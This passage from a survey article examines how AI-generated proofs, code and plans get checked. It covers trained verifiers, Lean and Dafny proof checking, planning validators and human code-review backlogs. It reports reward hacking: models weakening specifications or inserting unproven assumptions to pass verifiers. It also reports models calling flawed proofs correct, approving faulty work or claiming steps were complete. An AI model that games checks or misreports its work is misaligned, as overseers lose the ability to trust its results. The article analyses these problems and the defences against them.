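3. A meta-verifier learns to check the verifier's criticisms, using mathematicians' ratings of them.
4. The verifier trains again, but now the team multiplies its reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its criticisms.
5. A generator starts as a copy of the verifier and trains to write proofs that earn high scores from it.
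6. The generator's new proofs become training material for the next verifier, and the cycle repeats.

Without the meta-verifier, a verifier that correctly scores a flawed proof 0 would earn the full reward even if it had invented the fault it described. With the meta-verifier's rating in the reward, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed equally accurate. But the same meta-verifier measured that quality, so some of the improvement could come from criticisms that it rates more highly but that are no better.

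The generator also had to judge its own proofs. Without this training, it tended to call them correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Provided that the output has the right format, the reward is

0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-assessment × quality of self-criticism.

The verifier supplies the proof's score and the quality rating. If a proof deserves 0 and the generator rates it as perfect, the reward is 0. If the generator instead marks the proof as failed and gives good reasons, the reward is 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1, so the reward is higher for reporting a flaw than for hiding it, and highest for fixing it.

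As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder for mathematicians to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. For each new proof, the verifier writes many independent criticisms, and the meta-verifier assesses each one several times. If the meta-verifier upholds enough of the criticisms that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it upholds none, the proof gets 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds. The team says the automated labels agreed well with expert judgments but gives no figure.

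Mathematicians graded the finished system's best proofs from recent contests. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. This took a great deal of computation. The system began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 criticisms of each proof, then refined the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks or the system had completed 16 rounds.

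The same system also outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but its own verifier graded the answers. This comparison favours the system because its generator had been trained to score well with earlier versions of that verifier.

The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 was a separate model while it learned from mathematicians' judgments, but in the end one model both wrote and checked the proofs, so a separate verifier was no longer needed. The Qwen team has argued that verifiers must improve along with generators. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that the two can improve together, but its experiments include no generator trained against a frozen verifier, so they don't test whether the verifier has to improve.

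### Solving more or checking more

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between writing answers and checking them. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that verification becomes more valuable as the budget grows. They compare models trained to copy successful solutions with models trained on feedback about which of their own attempts are right.

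Their measure rewards a model for finding a correct solution early in its budget of H tokens. With n training examples, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the distance from the best achievable result is

copying solutions: at least H / √n in the worst case

using verification: at most H / n

If the number of training examples grows in proportion to the budget H, the shortfall from copying grows with √H, while the other method's shortfall stays about the same. Quadrupling both the budget and the training set would then double the disadvantage of copying.

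The difference arises because some correct solutions are longer and take more detours than others. A model that copies them also learns from the wasteful ones, while a reward shows which attempts are worth repeating. The proof requires that the original model's solutions vary widely and that a fair share are noticeably better than its average. Copying can work well if the solutions are all alike.

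Setlur and colleagues define verification broadly enough to include right-or-wrong rewards during training, so a model such as DeepSeek-R1 counts as using verification even if nothing checks its answers after training. Their theorem is a good argument for training with verification, but it doesn't show that a separate verifier should run on every answer.

Singhi and colleagues tested whether running one is worthwhile. If a system writes S solutions, checks each one V times, and each check is λ times as long as a solution, then

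total cost = S × (1 + λV).

A check by the trained verifier could be twice as long as the solution it checked, so writing one solution and checking it 32 times took as much compute as writing 65 solutions. Earlier studies often compared methods at the same number of solutions, which made verification seem to need less compute than it did.

Majority voting did better than using a verifier at small computing budgets. On competition mathematics, the trained 8-billion-parameter verifier needed eight times as much computation to match the best majority vote, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%, which is at most about five more correct answers on the 128 test problems. QwQ-32B, which was trained in long reasoning but not as a verifier, needed four times as much computation to match majority voting and 16 times as much to beat it by 2.5%.

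Checking helped more on hard problems, where the most common answer is more likely to be wrong. On a harder competition, the trained verifier nearly doubled the score of majority voting, though with 256 times the computation. When the computation budget grows tenfold, the best allocation has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

These results fit Setlur and colleagues' theorem, because majority voting can work very well for a model that learned from rewards. But voting requires short final answers that can match exactly. Two correct patches for the delivery bug could look different, and a hundred proofs of the same statement all reach the same conclusion, so comparing conclusions can't show which proofs are valid. For code and proofs, a developer usually can't replace verification with a vote.

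### Checking only some steps

A verifier can also save a coding agent hours of wasted work by catching a bad decision early. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy et al., 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to decide when to step in. The model scores each action the agent proposes, such as opening a file or editing a function. The agent goes ahead if the score is high; otherwise it proposes alternatives, and the verifier chooses among them.

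To create training data, the team took successful attempts by two strong models and had weaker and stronger models suggest different actions at the same points. It then carried out each action, and GPT-5.6 scored the actions using the results. When the small verifier is used, it has to judge an action before the action is carried out.

The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that two agents solved, with the cost relative to using no verifier.

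| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| The agent's own model checks every step | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| The agent's own model picks one of three complete attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| SWE-Verifier before training | 76.9% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 1.17 |
| SWE-Verifier after training | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
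| Perfect choice among three complete attempts | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |

The trained verifier asked for alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps. Training did little to raise the success rate, but it reduced unnecessary checks. MiniMax-M2.7 solved about nine more of the 500 tasks with the verifier than without one, but repeated runs varied by around a percentage point, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The cost figures exclude the small verifier because it ran on the team's own computers.

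Checking more often could make results worse. On a subset of 202 tasks, the agent solved 68.5% without a verifier, 72.3% when one version of the trained verifier intervened at 0.5% of steps, and 67.2% when it intervened at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest this happened because the verifier had learned to compare very different actions, while alternatives from one agent often differ only slightly.

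The bottom row shows how much verification would have to improve. For MiniMax-M2.7, choosing perfectly among three attempts would have added 6.7 percentage points, but using the agent's own model to choose added only 0.4. The agent had already written many of the missing solutions, but no verifier could reliably pick them out.

### Planner, generator and evaluator agents

Some developers divide a whole project among agents with different roles. In March 2026, Anthropic described such a system for building complete applications. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a specification, and a generator wrote the program. An evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would, reported faults, and sent the work back if it fell below a set standard.

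The specification described what the program should do but left most technical details open, because an early mistake there could spread through everything built on it. Before each stage of work, the generator and evaluator agreed on criteria for judging whether that stage was finished. One stage, for the level editor in a program for making video games, had 27 criteria.

An Anthropic engineer built the game maker with this system and with a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 both times. The single agent's editor looked reasonable, but characters in the finished game didn't respond to the controls. The full system's game worked, with some faults. Its run took six hours, according to First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents*, and cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's.

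This is one comparison, and the engineer judged the results personally. The single agent also had a far smaller budget. To show what the separate roles added, Anthropic would have had to give single agents 20 attempts, or let one work as long as the full system did.

Separating the roles didn't immediately produce a good verifier. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults, then rated them unimportant and approved the work. The engineer read the evaluator's records, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and revised its instructions over several rounds. This was still much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

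Stronger models later made parts of the system unnecessary. The table compares the system with an earlier one that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Part of the system | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting again in a fresh context, with notes from the previous agent | Essential | Dropped | Dropped |
| Building one feature at a time | Used | Used | Dropped |
| Planner | An agent divided the user's detailed specification into tasks | Wrote the specification | Kept |
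| Separate evaluator | None | Checked every stage | Kept, but checked only after the build |

The removed parts had helped a model keep track of long work, which Opus 4.6 could do without them. Without the planner, though, the generator started building at once and produced a program with fewer features. The planner had instructions to be ambitious, so giving the generator a similar instruction might have had some of the same effect. Anthropic doesn't report trying this.

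With Opus 4.6, the evaluator wasn't worth its cost on tasks the generator could already do reliably, but it still helped with harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. The specification required both features, but the generator had left them out.

This suggests that better models will eventually make the evaluator unnecessary for any particular task, but that the role may last much longer, because developers move on to harder tasks once a model can do the old ones alone. The evidence comes from a single engineer's work on a few programs, but Multi-step SWE also supports this conclusion, since even Claude Opus 5.5 often reported faulty steps as complete.

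### When separation helps

A second agent can help even if it runs on the same model. Anthropic's evaluator and generator both used Claude, yet the evaluator found faults that the generator had missed. MiniMax-M2.7, however, gained nothing from checking its own steps. One likely reason is that Anthropic's evaluator could use the finished program, which gave it new information, while MiniMax judged proposed actions before seeing their effects. The evaluator also had carefully revised instructions, and the tasks were very different, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

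A verifier that has only the same information as the generator must make different mistakes from the generator to be useful. This is why Lu and colleagues found larger gains when the verifier and generator came from different model families, and why Weaver benefits from a varied set of judges. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional judge helped less than the one before, because judges tend to share biases on hard questions.

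Training can also make a verifier's errors different from the generator's, but it has to cover the mistakes the verifier will meet. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study this mathematically for a generator that reasons in steps. Suppose the generator has a 10% chance of getting each step right. It would almost never complete 20 correct steps alone. If a perfect verifier lets it try each step up to 50 times, the generator has a 99.5% chance of passing each one and a 90% chance of completing all 20.

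Accepting a bad step is usually a worse mistake for a verifier than rejecting a good one, because later steps can build on the bad step, while a wrong rejection usually just means another attempt. Balcan and colleagues therefore count the two mistakes separately and show how a verifier can learn to rarely accept bad steps.

They also show that recordings of an expert checking the generator's work may be poor training data for a verifier. If the learned verifier rejects a step that the expert would have accepted, the generator tries something else, which may contain a mistake that never appeared in the recordings. In the worst case, the verifier accepts far more wrong steps than if it had trained on the attempts the generator made in response to the verifier's own verdicts.

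This supports training a verifier while it works with the generator, as Shao and colleagues did. But the proof assumes that the correctness of each step can be judged from the problem and the earlier steps, and that reliable judgments are available during training. It also covers only a generator that reacts to rejections without learning from them, so it does not address reward hacking during training.

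## What can proof checkers and classical planners take over from models?

A model verifier can only learn from reliable judgments about which steps are correct. For some tasks, a proof checker can make those judgments itself, so no trained verifier is needed. For some, a classical planner can also find a plan without a model. These programs don't learn, so they don't need to be updated when generators improve. But somebody must first describe the task in a formal language, and the description may be wrong.

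### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a theorem and its proof are both pieces of code:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : Nat) (ha : a % 2 = 0) (hb : b % 2 = 0) :
    (a + b) % 2 = 0 := by
  omega
```

The first two lines state that the sum of two even whole numbers is even. The word `omega` runs a program that searches for proofs about whole-number arithmetic. The program produces a proof made of elementary steps, and Lean's kernel then checks that each step follows from a fixed set of rules.

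Users have to trust the kernel, but not whatever found the proof. If `omega` has a bug or a language model makes a mistake in a proof, the kernel rejects the faulty step. The kernel is small enough for experts to study closely, and programmers have written independent versions that can check the same proofs.

The kernel therefore rejects the subtler mistakes of strong generators, which Zhou and colleagues' model verifiers often missed, as reliably as it rejects obvious ones. A generator could still exploit a bug in the kernel or one of two loopholes that users can check for. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and it allows added assumptions, called axioms. It warns about `sorry` and can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

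The kernel can check a proof written in English only after someone translates both the statement and the proof into Lean, a step mathematicians call formalisation. Models have become much better at this work. A leaderboard on the Lean website ranks systems by how many hard formalisation problems they have solved, and by September 2026 the leading system, Axiom Prover, had solved 264. In June, the organisers had written on the site that they hoped most of the problems would be out of reach of public models at launch. Axiom Prover is a specialised system, so its score doesn't show how well ordinary models do.

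Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by OpenAI's account, it took about 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Formalising the proof and verifying it mechanically took another 17 hours, which added about a fifth to the time.

### Proving that a program is correct

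Programmers can prove things about software in a similar way. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program looks for a value in a list and returns a position. Its specification makes three promises:

- The position is between zero and the length of the list.
- If the position is less than the length, the value is there.
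- The value doesn't occur anywhere before that position.

The program must return the zero-based position of the value's first occurrence in the list, or the list's length if the value doesn't occur.

Dafny has to prove that this program keeps its promises for every possible list, not just the few a test suite would try. It can't run the program on all of them, so the programmer adds a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the program moves to the next item. The invariant here is that no item before the current position equals the value. Dafny checks that this is true at the start, when there are no earlier items, and that each move keeps it true. So it is also true when the search ends, which proves the last promise.

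Dafny turns each check into a logical formula, called a proof obligation, which a separate program, an SMT solver, tries to prove. A wrong program fails at least one obligation, but a correct program can fail too if its invariants are too weak for the solver to finish the proof. Users have to trust more software than with Lean, including the solver and the translation into formulas.

### What models can prove about programs

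Ma and colleagues used program verifiers to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters on two tasks. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program and its specification and has to add the missing invariants and other proof annotations. In code generation, it receives only the specification and has to write both the program and the annotations.

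The team used human-written Dafny programs from DafnyBench and Python programs from SWE-Proof, which capture the behaviour required to fix real bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The Nagini verifier checks the Python programs. The table shows the share of test programs that the largest Qwen model got past the verifier before and after training, and the same share for two Claude models that did not have this training.

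| Task | Before | After | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation repair, DafnyBench | 67.4% | 76.7% | 90.7% | 95.4% |
| Code generation, DafnyBench | 66.1% | 93.5% | 92.7% | 97.6% |
| Annotation repair, SWE-Proof | 3.1% | 68.8% | – | – |
| Code generation, SWE-Proof | 56.3% | 100% | 95.4% | 97.3% |

The biggest improvement, from 3.1% to 68.8%, was in repairing annotations for the Python programs. These percentages would fit a test set as small as 32 programs, with successes rising from 1 to 22. For each run, the team also reported the version of the model that did best on the test programs, which makes the training look somewhat more effective than it was. Neither point can account for such a large improvement, but its exact size is uncertain.

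Repair is harder than code generation on SWE-Proof partly because the repair task uses only the 257 of 500 programs whose reference proofs need annotations. Nagini proves the other 243 without annotations. On DafnyBench, the trained model roughly matched the Claude models at writing programs with proofs but was well behind them at repairing annotations.

The team gave the model partial credit for the share of proof obligations it met, because nearly every attempt at a hard program failed and rewarding only complete proofs would have taught it little. On Dafny code generation, training with partial credit raised the success rate to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for a pass-or-fail reward.

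A model can also pass a program verifier by cheating. It can weaken the required result until any program satisfies it, exclude difficult inputs, or insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. Ma and colleagues' system compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for forbidden assumptions. Without cheating, a complete proof scores between 2 and 3 and an incomplete one between 0 and 1. A proof that passes by changing the specification scores below 0, and inserting an assumption brings the score to −2 or less. A proof checker alone doesn't end reward hacking, but a simple program can detect these particular cheats when people supply the specification.

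A proof that a program is correct doesn't show that it matches the software people use. In another experiment, the model had to write both a verified Python program and a patch for the real project, and the project's hidden tests checked the patch. At the start of training, 76.1% of attempts produced a verified program, but only 59.6% produced a patch that passed. At least 16.5% of attempts therefore produced a verified program but a patch that failed. During training, the two success rates peaked at 88.1% and 72.5%.

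### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. The document runs to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean's kernel needs to check only that the formal statements and definitions express the intended results, not the written arguments. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped formalise the proofs.

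The next release was much larger, and Lean had checked less of it. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had been formalised in Lean. (This is a share of results, so it need not match Liu's estimate that about half of the manuscripts were unverified.)

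OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). It also said some of the unformalised results could contain problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

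A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. A complete Lean proof that matched the manuscript could not have contained this error, so the withdrawn manuscripts presumably had no such proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs in some and correcting claims or a citation in others.

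These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but that figure is a poor estimate of the error rate because outsiders have checked only a small part of the release. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

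All ten results that OpenAI published in August had Lean proofs, compared with 42% of those it published in October. This suggests that formalisation hasn't kept pace with the model's output. The comparison is rough because OpenAI could choose which ten results to publish first and how long to spend on them. The October figure could also rise, since OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs, but Infobae still reported it as 42% on 29 November, almost eight weeks after the release.

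### Combining models with planning programs

A conventional program can help with planning by checking a model's plans or by doing the search itself. The design that Kambhampati and colleagues recommended for checking plans, called LLM-Modulo (2024), works as follows:

1. A model reads the task and proposes a plan.
2. External critics examine the plan. One might be the plan validator VAL, while others check a deadline or a budget.
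3. If a critic rejects the plan, a controller gathers the objections and sends them back to the model.
4. The model tries again until the critics accept a plan or the attempts run out.

The critics for hard requirements must be sound, meaning they never accept a plan that breaks the written rules. A weak model may therefore fail or take a long time, but it can't get an invalid plan accepted. Useful objections from the critics can make success more likely, but the system still fails if the model never proposes a valid plan. Besides proposing plans, the model can help convert them into a critic's format or draft the rules for people to review.

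*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (December 2025) describes a system in which a model turns a request in ordinary language into PDDL and a classical planner searches for a plan. Other model-based agents use error messages from the planner and the validator to correct the PDDL, for up to four rounds. The system then translates the plan back into ordinary language.

The table gives average success rates with and without this system on PlanBench and on Natural Plan, a benchmark about arranging trips and meetings.

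| Model | PlanBench, model alone | PlanBench, with planner | Natural Plan, model alone | Natural Plan, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% | 38.0% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 97.5% | 57.8% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6% | 97.8% | 91.9% | 91.7% |

With the planner, GPT-5-mini gained about 15 points on PlanBench, while Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing because it was already close to perfect. Newer or more capable models don't always need the planner less. GPT-5.4 is the stronger of the two OpenAI models, but without the planner it did much worse than GPT-5-mini, perhaps because it reasoned less before answering.

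The planner helped more on harder tasks. GPT-5-mini alone solved 26% of the floor-painting tasks from Floortile and none of the sandwich-making tasks from Childsnack. With the planner, it solved 69% and 34%, respectively.

The planner helped less on Natural Plan, whose tasks mostly involve finding times and places that fit every constraint rather than a long sequence of actions. Some of the benchmark's reference answers are also questionable. Its trip-planning tasks count a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 counted it only in the city of departure.

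GPT-5-mini judged whether each final plan matched the reference answer. When it judged the same set of plans three times, the success rate varied by up to 12 points, so small differences in the table mean little. VAL would have given the same result every time, but it can check only the PDDL plan, not whether the PDDL describes the task correctly.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Suppose the online shop wants a program that sorts prices from lowest to highest, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. In Dafny, it could look like this:

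```
method Sort(prices: seq<int>) returns (sorted: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |sorted| ==> sorted[i] <= sorted[j]
{
  sorted := [];
}
```

The line beginning with `ensures` is the specification. It requires that no price in the output be higher than a later one. The program ignores the prices it receives and returns an empty list. An empty list has no prices to compare, so it meets the specification, and Dafny proves the program correct. The proof has no error, but a customer who asks for 30, 10 and 20 in order sees no prices.

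Requiring the output to be as long as the input wouldn't be enough, because the program could return 0, 0, 0. If every output price also had to appear in the input, it could return 10, 10, 10. The specification must require each price to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input:

```
  ensures multiset(sorted) == multiset(prices)
```

A multiset records how many times each item occurs but ignores the order. With both requirements, only 10, 20, 30 is acceptable. The specification still doesn't limit running time, so a program that takes an hour to sort a thousand prices could pass.

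People can test a specification like any other verifier, by giving it right and wrong outputs and seeing which it accepts. The empty list reveals the first gap, and 10, 10, 10 reveals a later one. A specification can also be too strict. If it required each price to be higher than the one before, no program could satisfy it when two products cost the same. The proof checker can't correct either kind of mistake, so people have to check whether the specification matches what they meant.

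### How faithfully models translate

Models increasingly write formal statements as well as proofs, so they can introduce this kind of mistake themselves. Even carefully maintained collections contain errors. *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of mathematical conjectures in Lean, asks contributors to report and fix "misformalisations", statements whose Lean version doesn't match the original. Ma and colleagues cite studies in which models wrote specifications that were too weak when they also had to write the program. Their own results avoid this problem because people supplied the specifications.

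A formal proof can also differ from the argument it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. In that case the result would stand, but Lean wouldn't have checked the proof that mathematicians are reading.

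These cases show that mismatches happen, but not how often. The planning system's results give a rough indication of the rate, because a classical planner working from a wrong description will usually produce a wrong plan. With GPT-5.4, the system produced a correct plan for 97.5% of PlanBench tasks, so the PDDL must nearly always have been good enough. However, PlanBench uses well-known domains, and the models may have seen PDDL versions of them in training.

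Translation seems to have been less reliable for Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. On hard versions with long corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% by itself and 20% with the planner. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% to 68%, while GPT-5-mini improved from about 13% to 34%. Since the two Gemini models could solve most of the puzzles directly, many of their additional failures with the planner probably came from describing the puzzle in PDDL or translating the plan back.

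A direct measurement would need experts to compare a large sample of formal statements with the originals. Checking whether the code runs isn't enough, since the faulty sorting specification runs without any warning. Counting finished proofs isn't enough either, because a weak statement is often easier to prove than the intended one.

### Work without a usable specification

Much of the work people give to models has no written specification that a program could check it against. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers on AI in software and chip design, reports this problem at every level. Software projects depend on conventions that experienced programmers know but have never written down, so a patch can meet every stated requirement and still break one.

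Chip designers have exact formulas for scoring a design, but the formulas leave out some of what matters. When placing components, designers often use an estimate of total wire length, because a computer can calculate it quickly and it tends to be lower in good designs. The estimate ignores whether too many wires crowd into one area and whether signals will arrive in time, so a generator that minimises it can get an excellent score and still produce a poor chip. More complete checks exist, but some require a detailed simulation or a physical measurement for every design, so a model can produce designs much faster than engineers can evaluate them.

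In mathematics, Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it is new or interesting. At the online shop, a program can prove that the basket adds the delivery charge exactly once, but not that a new checkout will be easier to use. The owner could require the checkout form to have at most five fields, but a form with five confusing fields would pass.

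## What happens when people must check faster output?

A person has to judge whether the shop's new checkout form is confusing, and can judge only so many changes in a day. The effects of this limit are easiest to see in software firms, whose systems record when somebody submits a change, who reviews it and when it becomes part of the product. A colleague usually reads the proposed change, called a pull request, and either approves it or sends it back. An approved change is then merged into the main version of the code.

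### A backlog at the online shop

Suppose the shop's programmers submit 20 patches a day, and four reviewers can each read six. Together they can read 24, so they keep up. Coding agents then raise the number of patches to 62 a day, and the shop adds two reviewers, who raise the capacity to 36. Now

backlog after t days = (patches submitted per day − patches reviewed per day) × t = 26 × t.

After 20 working days, 520 patches are waiting, and a new one will wait about 14 days for review. The formula doesn't include the reviewers' accuracy, so the backlog would grow just as fast if they caught every mistake.

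The review backlog grows faster when reviewers send patches back. If they return 20% of patches, and every returned patch is resubmitted with the same chance of being returned again, each patch needs 1.25 reviews on average. The 62 daily patches then require about 78 reviews a day.

Waiting times also rise before reviewers reach their limit, because patches arrive irregularly and some take longer to read. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, which treats the team as a single reviewer,

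average days until a review is finished = 1 / (reviews possible per day − patches submitted per day).

With the original capacity of 24 patches a day, the average wait is a quarter of a day when 20 patches arrive daily and a full day when 23 arrive. A 15% increase in patches makes the average wait four times as long.

### Slower review at hundreds of firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton measured what happens when people must check faster output. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps engineering departments track their work.

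Firms adopted AI tools at different times. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, Chen and Stratton compared how each firm changed after adoption with how other firms changed over the same period, so that anything affecting all firms equally would cancel out. In an earlier analysis, they dated adoption from a firm's first business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, two AI coding tools.

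The method can still mislead if firms adopt agents just as they begin an ambitious project, which would lengthen reviews even without agents. By early 2026, 95% of the firms had adopted agents, leaving few for comparison.

Chen and Stratton released one version of the paper in October and an updated one in November. The table shows the changes after firms adopted coding agents. The October figures come from Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), and the November figures come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

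| | October version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | More than 700 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Time in review | +49% (until merged) | +56.1% (until approved) |
| Completed work | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |

In the October version, the average time from submitting a change to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back nearly doubled (Hale, 2026, *AI agents are great at writing new code*). In the November version, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer.

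Completed work means tasks a firm marked as finished in its planning software. The November increase of 13.7% may mean firms had begun to turn extra code into finished work, but the sample of firms also changed between versions. Either way, completed work grew much less than code.

Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff, a software writer, had argued that most teams faced with large amounts of AI code approve it without much thought, but he changed his mind after reading the paper. He now thinks review takes longer because reviewers are catching the extra mistakes. This is plausible, but bug reports can miss serious failures, and the paper has no data on outages. The paper also hasn't been peer reviewed.

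### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete a programmer's lines. The cumulative increase was 140% once developers also had interactive agents and 180% once they had autonomous ones. The number of projects rose by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

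Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by how poorly AI substitutes for the human part of the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that AI and human effort are useful only in fixed proportions. If both start at 1 and have equal weight, a standard economic formula with this elasticity gives

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI effort and H is human effort. Raising A to 2.8 increases output by 24%, and even unlimited AI effort would increase it by only 26%. If human effort also rises by half, output increases by 80%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show how a huge increase in coding can produce a modest increase in software.

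Releases are an imperfect measure of useful output. Quartz (2026) points out that the study doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use, and that some of the gap may come from a delay between writing code and releasing it.

### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

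It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. This overstates the effect of AI, because other things changed at the company too. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and with that of coworkers in the same month, and more cautiously estimated an increase to 1.46 times. The median size of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

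Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, the same rates as in the shop's backlog. The company avoided an ever-growing queue by changing how it reviewed:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

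If the shares and the growth in volume cover the same periods, the number of changes that received a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold. Review became partly automated, and the average change received less human attention.

Skipping human review also made the company look faster than its reviewers were. Before the rise in volume, 90% of merged changes with written comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The time for all changes fell sooner than this because more of them skipped human review.

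Quality did not appear to fall sharply. The share of changes that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier work also fell slightly. Once an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to fix a bug next than to add a feature.

These measures can't show that the lighter review was good enough. A high merge rate is weak evidence of quality once the company has relaxed the conditions for merging. Developers undo a change only if somebody notices a fault, and even then they may fix it with a new change instead. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, so they rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

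At the typical firm in Chen and Stratton's study, by contrast, reviewers commented more on each change. The company's target may be one reason for the difference, since counting merged pull requests rewards quick approval. But we can't tell from one company whether such targets usually have this effect.

### Ways to reduce the backlog

The most direct response is to assign more people to review. In Chen and Stratton's November version, firms spent 43.4% more labour on review and 22.7% less on coding. But 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code. New reviewers need time to learn it, so firms can't expand human review as quickly as they can start more agents.

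Firms can also have an AI tool review each change first. About 80% of Chen and Stratton's firms used such tools by March 2026, yet AI wrote only 23.3% of the review comments, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. These tools help only if they catch mistakes the generator misses and let people skip some of the reading. Otherwise, they add comments that people must check.

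Another option is to keep each change small. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests were merged slightly faster than people's, and suggests this may be because they were narrower in scope. This is weak evidence that small changes help, since agents may also get the easier tasks. Splitting a large patch also leaves the same amount of code to check, so it helps only if the smaller pieces are easier to understand.

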